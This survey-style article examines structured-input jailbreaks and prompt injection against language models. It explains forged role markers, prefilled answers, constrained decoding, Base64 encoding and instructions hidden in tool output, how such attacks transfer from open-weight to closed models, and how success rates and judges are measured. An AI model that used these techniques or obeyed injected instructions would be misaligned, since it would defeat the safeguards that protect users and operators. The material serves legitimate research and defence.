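# Structured-input jailbreaks of language models and their transfer from open-weight to closed models

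## How chat models read their input, and where structure can be exploited

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on persuasion, such as asking the model to play a character or approaching a forbidden subject gradually. Structured-input jailbreaks instead exploit the format of the input. A user may write a request as a data record or code, imitate the markers that separate one speaker from another, or write the first words of the model's answer. A related attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in a web page or email that the model processes for someone else.

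Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and try structured-input jailbreaks on it at home. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models, which the public can reach only through a provider's service. Attackers and safety testers both care how well an attack's success on an open-weight model predicts its success on a closed one, which depends partly on how chat models read text.

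### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these tokens. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Tell me a story", which a tokenizer could cut into four tokens. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values that represents some of the token's meaning. The network uses these vectors and their positions to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

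Let x stand for everything in the sequence before the answer, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them. The formula has no separate term for authorship, so any information about who is speaking has to be in the tokens.

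Developers first train a network on a huge body of text, which yields a "base" model that continues any document. They then fine-tune it on conversations. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, cautions developers that even after fine-tuning, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens.

Safety training is part of the same stage. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A refusal is therefore a learned continuation, produced because training has made its opening tokens probable after certain requests. Training examples cannot include every wording of every request. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks, describes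 a conflict between developers' wish for a model that follows instructions and their wish for one that refuses some of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to follow an instruction its developers want it to refuse. Because the software usually samples among the probable tokens, a prompt that fails once may succeed later.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Suppose a user asks what 2 + 2 is, the assistant answers 4, and the user then asks about 9 / 2. An application stores this as three messages, each with a role ("user" or "assistant") and content. The model takes a single token sequence as input, so a chat template joins the messages in a fixed layout that marks the speaker of each.

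OpenAI uses this sum in its guide to "harmony", the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. The sequence begins with a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that separates this label from the content, the question, and a marker that closes the message. The assistant's answer follows in the same format, with an extra label to show that it was the final answer and not working notes. The second question comes next. The sequence ends with the opening of another assistant message, still empty, and the model continues from there. The application deletes the working notes from the first answer before it sends the sequence. The model's only record of its earlier turn is the text that the application includes.

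These role markers are conventions that vary between models. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts a pair of markers around each user message, while the other puts a speaker's label before every message, and either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Models learn to take turns during training, and the markers trigger that behavior. If a developer leaves out the empty assistant message at the end of the template, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

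Many role markers are special tokens, artificial vocabulary entries that the tokenizer treats as indivisible. A platform can use ordinary software to strip them from user input before the text reaches the network. Inside the network, a marker is a vector like any other token, and no component prevents text after a "user" marker from having the effect of text after a "system" marker. The model distinguishes speakers only to the extent that it learned to in training.

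Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models, which receive instructions and data through the same input, with the old telephone network. That network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Parameterised queries similarly protect databases against SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a field meant for data, because the database engine can never interpret the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have nowhere to apply such a fix, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely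 as SQL injection.

Developers have responded by training models to rank messages by their source. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the roles from highest authority to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message contains basic settings, the developer message contains the application builder's instructions, and tool messages contain output from other programs. OpenAI also says that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, assigns an authority level to every instruction and places hard safety boundaries above any user request. David C describes all such training as an overlay on a technology that makes no distinction of its own.

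That is a claim about guarantees, and it leaves open how often the learned boundary holds in practice, which may be very often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT known to the company fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, but it gives no overall rate. The same article describes a 2025 email attack that worked in half of the tests. That email was ordinary office prose with no forged markers.

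### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user works against the provider's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. In a 2026 post on its safeguards, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual prompts meant to bypass them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) illustrates prompt injection with a user who asks an assistant to research apartments by certain criteria. One of the listings contains text meant to make the assistant pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

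Neither of these injections calls for dangerous output. Recommending an apartment is a normal task for an assistant, so training a model to refuse dangerous content doesn't stop it from complying. To resist, the model has to detect that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it.

Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complains that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. His own definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, depend on how an application builds its prompt. Injection requires a developer to join trusted instructions to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters of the model itself. By these definitions, a customer who types a new instruction into a translation app and gets a poem instead of a translation has carried out an injection, even though no third party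 was involved and the app's operator is the one wronged. OpenAI's definition would exclude this case because it requires an outsider who is neither the user nor the AI. A sensible working definition that covers both users and third parties is that prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model processes, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology once classified jailbreaking as a form of "direct" prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls a misclassification. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats both as types of adversarial prompt. The two categories overlap. For example, instructions on a web page may be designed to elicit content that the model should refuse to anyone, which makes the attack a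 jailbreak as well as a prompt injection. The two also share techniques, since an attacker can forge a role marker in a user's message or in a document that the model retrieves.

### Four places where structure enters

The first kind of structure an attacker can exploit is the **format of the request**. Someone who wants a packing list for a wet weekend can ask in a sentence, or fill in a data record with fields for the destination, the weather and the number of days. A capable model will produce much the same list from either. This type of jailbreak works when the model still understands the request in its new form but no longer refuses it.

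**Role markers** can be imitated in ordinary text. Thomas (2025) describes a harmless test from March 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. He proposed that the model think of a number from one to five and let him guess it. He then sent a single message containing a wrong guess, a made-up reply to it, a second guess, a made-up reply declaring that guess correct, and a question about whether he had won. Both models said he had. He used no special tokens, only the words "Bot" and "User" as labels. The test is small and old, and a model might simply agree with the user in a game with nothing at stake. Still, it shows that text inside one user's turn can function as several turns. Willison relays later evidence that models also use writing style as a cue to who is speaking.

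A third point of attack is the **beginning or permitted format of the answer**. The model normally generates y₁ and the next few tokens in the formula above. With a prefill, somebody else supplies them and the model continues. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks for a reply in JSON, a common data format, and the application starts the reply with an opening brace and a field called "name". The model then completes the record instead of writing an introductory sentence. Hugging Face's library also lets a developer prefill the model's reasoning, before the answer begins.

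Constrained decoding goes further than a prefill because it acts at every step. The software sets the probability of any token that would break a given grammar or schema to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If the schema for "Is the moon bigger than the sun?" permits only "yes" or "no", the model cannot say that the question is too easy or give an ordinary refusal, however probable those replies were, because the schema doesn't allow full sentences.

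Finally, the sequence can include **content fetched by tools**. When a user of gpt-oss asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a request to a weather program, and the application inserts the result (sunny, 20 degrees) into the sequence as a message labeled with the tool's name. If the weather service added an instruction to write all replies in rhyme, that would enter the sequence too. The model should treat the instruction as part of the tool's report and keep replying in prose.

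An attack can combine several of these weaknesses. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) placed forged role markers inside tool output, so that text from the least trusted source resembled system and user messages.

### What an attacker can see and change

The openings an attacker can use depend on how they access the model. A person running an open-weight model writes the token sequence directly, while a person typing into a chat website fills one slot in a template that someone else controls.

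| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine | The parameters, the chat template and the probability of every token | The entire sequence, including markers, system message and start of the answer; the decoding rules |
| Raw API (a programming interface) to a closed model | The replies, and any further data the provider returns | The messages and their roles; often the output schema, and with some providers the start of the answer |
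| Consumer chat product | The replies on the screen | The user's own messages and files |

When a developer sends a list of messages through an API, the provider's software applies the template. Zhu and colleagues note that the developer can still indirectly influence where the special tokens fall, even when their definitions are secret. They consider direct injection of special tokens infeasible in chat products that run on proprietary models, since outsiders know neither the weights nor the template. But services such as Poe and HuggingChat host open-weight models, so an attacker there can look up the template despite having only a text box.

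A prompt injection attacker is in a weaker position than any of these. Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who sees neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions and controls only what one tool returns.

Providers also add defences outside the model. For Claude Fable 5, a closed model released in 2026, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring in addition to the model's own safety training. Its cybersecurity classifiers are deliberately set to block some harmless requests so that they catch more harmful ones. When an attack on such a product fails, an outside tester may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the attack. An open-weight model on a private machine has none of these outside defences unless its owner adds them.

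This unequal access makes transfer important. An attack transfers when it is developed on one model, the source, and succeeds on another, the target, without further adaptation. An attacker can study the internals of an open-weight source for as long as needed, with no provider watching, and then spend only a few attempts on the closed target. If attacks transfer well, keeping the weights and the template secret protects a provider less than it seems to, and tests on open-weight models give early warning about closed ones. If they transfer badly, a high success rate on an open-weight model is mostly evidence about that model. Chang and colleagues report that templates borrowed from open-weight models worked against closed models whose own templates they could not see.

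Transfer also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a scale that rates jailbreaks against cybersecurity safeguards on four factors, including how easily others could find and reproduce the technique. A method that someone can develop on a downloaded model and that works unchanged on a commercial one would rate high on that factor.

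## How jailbreak success is measured

To test whether an attack transfers, researchers compare its attack success rate (ASR) on the source model with its ASR on the target. An ASR is the share of attempts, or of requests, that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. The same attack on the same model can have very different ASRs depending on which harmful requests the researchers choose, how many tries they allow and how the judge grades the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims about safer systems and stronger attacks rest on ASRs that are not comparable or on measurements with low validity. For instance, a team that gives an open-weight model ten tries per request and a closed model only one would probably find a higher ASR on the open-weight model even if the two were equally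 vulnerable.

### Five sets of harmful requests

Most jailbreak studies take their requests from public benchmarks, so that others can repeat the test. Five are especially common.

| Benchmark | Built by | Requests | Subjects | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | 520 | Harmful instructions of many kinds | Refusal-phrase matching in early studies, model judges in later ones |
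| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | 400 | Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment, copyright and others | Its own fine-tuned classifier |
| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues, 2024 | 100 | Ten categories, including malware, fraud, privacy and physical harm | A general model with a grading prompt |
| StrongREJECT | Souly and colleagues, 2024 | 313 | Disinformation, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime, sexual content, violence | Its own scoring rubric, applied by a model |
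| ClearHarm | Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025 | 179 | Mainly weapons of mass destruction | Borrowed from other benchmarks |

AdvBench is the oldest of these benchmarks. Zou and colleagues published it together with GCG, a program that searches for tokens to append to a request to make the model more likely to begin an agreeable answer. Each request therefore comes with a target for the answer (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026, *ADVERSA*). According to *Strong but Brittle* (2025), the benchmark focuses on eliciting any response that tries to comply. That is a low bar, since such a response may contain nothing useful.

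HarmBench is more varied. Some of its requests come with a passage of text that the model needs in order to answer, and others concern copyright. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) excluded both kinds from the HarmBench requests it used for validation, so two studies that use HarmBench may not have used the same requests. Responses on some subjects are also hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the example of subtle propaganda, which may be much harder for a judge to detect than explicit violence, and offers a reduced set of requests that are easier to judge. Using the reduced set makes the ASR more reliable but covers fewer kinds of harm.

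The main weakness of JailbreakBench is its small size. If half of its 100 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Its ten categories include expert advice and government decision-making as well as malware and physical harm, and a single average can hide which categories an attack affected.

StrongREJECT has detailed questions that only a specific answer can satisfy. ClearHarm is limited to unambiguously harmful requests. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) describes its focus as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) lists biological, chemical, nuclear and cybersecurity threats.

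Published results differ on how hard ClearHarm is to attack. *STACK* (2025), which shares some authors with ClearHarm, reports much lower success rates on it than on StrongREJECT for several attack methods. It suggests that other datasets may overstate how much attacks help with catastrophic misuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared ClearHarm's first 50 requests with HarmBench, using PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another. Every attacking model had a substantially higher success rate on ClearHarm. Both results can be true, because the studies used different attacks and comparison benchmarks, but the second is a reason not to assume that models defend best against the most dangerous requests.

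All five benchmarks were still in use in 2026. In September, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) described AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench's requests as widely used. The study of prefill attacks used ClearHarm as its main benchmark and StrongREJECT as a supplement, and the study of intention deception used AdvBench and ClearHarm. AdvBench has been public for three years, so developers may have trained models to refuse its exact requests, and those models may still answer a new request on the same subject. Newer sets avoid this problem for a while. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) introduced two, DeepHarm and Propensity. DeepHarm's requests are technically specific and ask for information that is harmful in itself. Propensity's requests are more general but more open about their harmful purpose.

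### Counting attempts and requests

Suppose a researcher sends each of N requests to a model k times. There are two common ways to calculate the ASR:

ASR per attempt = successful attempts / (N × k)

ASR per request = requests with at least one success / N

The success rate per request is never lower than the rate per attempt, and it can be far higher. If each of ten independent attempts at a request has an 8.5% chance of success, all ten fail with probability 0.915¹⁰, or about 0.41, so at least one succeeds about 59% of the time. A paper could report the same attack as 8.5% effective per attempt or 59% effective per request.

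That calculation assumes that every request has the same 8.5% chance. Real models almost always refuse some requests and only occasionally refuse others. If ten out of 100 requests succeed on 85% of attempts and the other ninety never do, the ASR per attempt is still 8.5%, but the ASR per request after ten attempts is only 10%, because repeating the other ninety doesn't help.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give the general form. Let P be the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen request safely. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in k attempts is

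Πₖ = 1 − E[Pᵏ],

where E is the average over requests. Someone who compounds one pooled rate calculates 1 − (E[P])ᵏ instead, which is at least as large and usually larger. The formula treats repeated samples of the same request as independent of each other, so the error comes entirely from ignoring the differences between requests.

The same paper derives that, for large k, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵛ × p̂ᵏ, where p̂ is the highest value that P can approach and v depends on how many requests are close to it. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p̂ is 1 and only the slower factor, k⁻ᵛ, remains. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, p̂ was 1 without an attack and about 0.9 under GCG. At 0.9, even the safest request has a 65% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer in ten tries. For a stronger OpenAI model, the share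 still shrank at the slower rate under attack. The gap between a small source model and a strong target can therefore change with the number of tries, so a transfer study that reports only one value of k gives an incomplete comparison.

Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each prompt after seeing the last reply, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Providers may also react to earlier attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because harmful queries frequently triggered account suspensions.

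Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, avoid a single yes-or-no result. They argue that one sampled answer is too unreliable, and point out that GPT-4 could give different answers to the same prompt even at a sampling temperature of 0, which should make it pick the most probable token each time. They instead draw ten answers to every jailbreak prompt. A judge J compares each answer rⱼ with the original request p and gives it a score from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They then compute

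strength = (J(p, r₁) + … + J(p, r₁₀)) / 10

success = max{J(p, r₁), …, J(p, r₁₀)}.

A prompt's strength is the mean score of its ten answers, which measures how consistently it gets past the model's training. Its success is the highest of the ten scores, which measures the best answer an attacker could get in ten tries. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. If all ten answers score 0.5, both measures are 0.5, so this prompt has higher strength but lower success than the first. Angell and colleagues use strength on the source model to predict success on the target model, where they count a maximum score of at least 0.5 as a success.

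A maximum over many tries is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. After 100 tries per request, a model that never complied would have an apparent ASR of 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false positives disproportionately benefit Best-of-N, an attack that samples a very large number of answers to slightly altered prompts and keeps the one most likely to be harmful.

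### What the judge counts as success

The judging method that takes the least compute is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide" and count the answer as a success if none appear. Halder and colleagues compared this method with a model judge on four closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and phrase matching gave the higher ASR. Phrase matching is particularly unsuitable for constrained decoding, because when the schema rules out an ordinary refusal, the lack of a refusal phrase doesn't show whether the model was willing to help.

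A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless. To take a harmless example, a model that should refuse to explain how to bake bread might reply after a jailbreak that baking is rewarding, that one should combine the right ingredients, and that the loaf is ready when it is done. Phrase matching would count this as a success, although nobody could bake bread from it. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reports that Souly and colleagues found many such "empty" jailbreaks among attacks with high success rates. An answer can also be detailed but wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier findings that many apparent successes were invented or practically useless instructions, and that some models give deceptive answers that only sound harmful.

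Model judges read the answer itself. Some are classifiers fine-tuned for the task, as with HarmBench, and others are general chat models with a grading prompt. Gao compared one classifier and three small general models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that the humans agreed with, and recall is the share of the answers humans considered harmful that the judge also labeled harmful. Gao's figures imply that the humans considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column below, calculated from the same figures, gives the ASR that each judge would have reported.

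| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

These differences are very large for one fixed set of answers. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, so better instructions or larger models might narrow the differences. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because the answers came from its own validation set.

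Other comparisons have also found wide disagreement. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on 300 conversation samples labeled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The students' agreement with each other was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 86% for gpt-oss-20b, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. Angell and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, but with StrongREJECT's grading prompt and on different material, so the 66% does not apply directly to their scores. In a small study, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels better than the other judges it tested, whether or not the target model had defences.

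*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic about automated judges. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under five attack methods, and found that four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average. But the annotators saw only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the output in a typical test. The finding therefore applies only to flagged answers, and a judge's accuracy over a whole experiment should be higher.

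The selection still matters for published attack success rates, because these rates count flagged answers. By the paper's counts, humans considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. The percentages printed beside those counts are swapped, but the counts fit the paper's statement that the number of answers falls as the harm score rises. Annotators labeled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the content was factually wrong.

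Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* propose multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. An ASR of 60% from a judge with a precision of 0.835 becomes about 50%. The correction removes false positives but cannot recover harmful answers that the judge missed, so it would move the already low estimate from Qwen2.5-3B further from the human figure. It also requires knowing the judge's precision for the attack and model being tested. A judge that works well on one model's answers may do worse on another's style, so part of an apparent difference between source and target models may come from the judge.

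Rubric judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Owiredu-Ashley uses five levels: explicit refusal, a softer refusal that offers alternatives, general content that nobody could act on, detailed and mostly usable content, and a complete answer. Three models score each answer, which counts as a jailbreak if the median score is at least 4. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also uses a five-point scale, but counts level 3, partial compliance with significant caveats or missing steps, as harmful. A partial answer could therefore count as a success in this study but not in Owiredu-Ashley's.

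A panel of judges reduces the influence of one erratic judge but does not remove errors that all the judges share. The AI4I study of deployed models uses a panel of five. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, the three judges were also the three models under attack, so each sometimes graded its own answers.

### The jailbreak tax

Even a usable answer may be worse than the one the model would have given without a jailbreak. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues reported this loss of quality, known as the "jailbreak tax". A jailbreak that puts the question in cipher or inside an elaborate role-play makes the task harder, so the model may make mistakes in its answer. If the loss is large, a high attack success rate (ASR) overstates the danger.

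Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic on five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them with ciphers, to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could compare accuracy with and without each jailbreak. They defined the loss as

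(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

Losses are relative to the starting score, so a fall from 60% to 45% would be a loss of 25%. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% on average (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the paper ranks as the strongest universal attack on deployed safeguards.

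Much of the difference between models came from how well they decoded the questions. In an audit of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question were much more likely to answer it correctly. The loss also rose with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the question, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This suggests that a brief change of format should cause a smaller loss than a complicated cipher, although token count is only a rough measure of complexity.

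The two studies may not conflict. Zhu, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work had not tested the most capable models, and their results for Haiku 4.5 show a substantial jailbreak tax. Their design also favors the attacker. For each combination of jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks. An attacker without an answer key would have trouble choosing among them, and would probably get less accurate answers than the study reports.

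Multiple-choice questions are also easier than most harmful projects, because a model can guess correctly or recognise an answer it could not have produced. Jailbroken models lost more performance on questions that needed more reasoning. The loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall of biology. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, agentic task, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The evidence that jailbroken models keep their abilities is therefore good for factual questions but weak for long projects.

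If the pattern holds beyond Claude, it makes small open-weight models harder to use as stand-ins for closed ones. A jailbreak might produce muddled answers on a small source model and accurate ones on a stronger target. A researcher who discarded it because of the muddled answers would underestimate the danger to the closed model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft ratings

An attack success rate (ASR) gives equal weight to a jailbreak that produces an insult and one that produces a working cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Kumari reported on in November 2026, instead rates a successful technique by what it lets an attacker do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

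| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by an expert | A novice can automate a task with little effort |
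| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look up the technique and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two "ease" components measure likelihood. The combined scores produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new stays at the bottom of the scale however easily it spreads. A high jailbreak tax limits the capability gain score, because a technique that badly damages the model's answers could not earn a 3.

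Because jailbreaks are scored against existing tools, the scale moves over time. An ability that counts as a gain in 2026 may be widely available by 2028, and the same jailbreak would then score lower. A flaw that scores 0 still needs attention, but the Forum expects ordinary platform policies and standard security ratings to deal with it.

The framework covers only cyber risk, so it does not rate jailbreaks that elicit help with biological weapons, the kind of request for which researchers built ClearHarm. Version 1.0 is also a draft, open for comments until 21 December 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The publication calls the draft strikingly similar to one that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, proposed in July after work with partner organisations, but it could not confirm that one led to the other.

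## Theories and internal probes of why format weakens refusal

An attack success rate measures how often a jailbreak works but not why. The reason matters for transfer because a jailbreak should be more likely to carry over from an open-weight model to a closed one if it exploits a weakness common to most safety training than if it exploits a quirk of one model. Researchers have looked for explanations in how developers train models and in the values a network computes as it processes a request.

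### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis, but says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well understood.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can set these goals against each other. Suppose a user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. After that opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because agreement is rarely followed by refusal in the pretraining data.

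Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of them, while asking for a neutral greeting succeeded on 6%. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25%, and reversed versions of those instructions succeeded on none. So the content of the instruction mattered, although the difference between the two openings comes from only five requests. Neither opening worked on Claude v1.3.

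Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a format in which it never learned to refuse. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoded requests with encoded answers succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo they succeeded 3% of the time, and 91% of the responses were unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless encoded request, so its inability to read Base64 probably protected it. The paper lists unusual output formats such as JSON as another example of mismatched generalisation.

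If gaps in safety training explain why format weakens refusal, a format should work best when it is rare in that training but the model can still read it, and training the model to refuse in that format should fix the problem. If competing objectives explain it, even a very familiar format could work, as long as an ordinary refusal would break the format's rules. Removing those rules should then restore refusal.

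Wei and colleagues argue that larger models alone would solve neither problem. They trace competing objectives to the training objective, which penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained version even during safety training. Larger models also learn to read more formats, which can widen the gap in coverage. Consistent with this, Anthropic later found that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

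Training a model against one type of jailbreak can block it, but may also make the model refuse harmless requests in the same format. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the study, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format as well as the harmful content. At least one other attack still succeeded on each of the study's 32 requests.

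The explanations are hard to separate by success rates alone, because the strongest attacks combined several techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that attacks a model resists separately can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. But a combination can also contain more instructions that conflict with refusing, so its success would fit both explanations. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, since they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

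### Safety training in the first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin the same way. On 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

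The formula for the probability of an answer shows why this could be a problem. For a harmful answer with tokens h₁ to hₙ,

P(h₁ … hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁).

Training can make the product close to zero by making h₁ very unlikely, even if the second factor stays close to 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker gets h₁ into the sequence another way, nothing prevents the model from completing the answer.

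Qi and colleagues tested how much a refusal depends on its opening by starting the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with short refusal phrases. Depending on the phrase, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for base Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for base Gemma-7B. A base model can therefore behave almost as safely as a safety-trained one if its answers begin with a refusal phrase.

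They then ran the trained and base versions of each model on the same harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y)),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to token y. D is zero when the two models agree completely. It was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones, so that is where safety training had changed the models most.

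The paper attributes this to how models are trained. People who write example answers don't usually write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and once these almost always begin with a refusal, the model is rarely trained on the later tokens of a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the training deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary harmless examples. The success rate of GCG, the suffix search published with AdvBench, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. An attack that only varies the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. The comparison was with the original model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training itself. Deeper training also did not remove the vulnerability,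 since GCG still succeeded 19.0% of the time.

Later work found that the depth of safety training varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure. So shallow safety training is common in the models that Qi and colleagues studied, but not inevitable.

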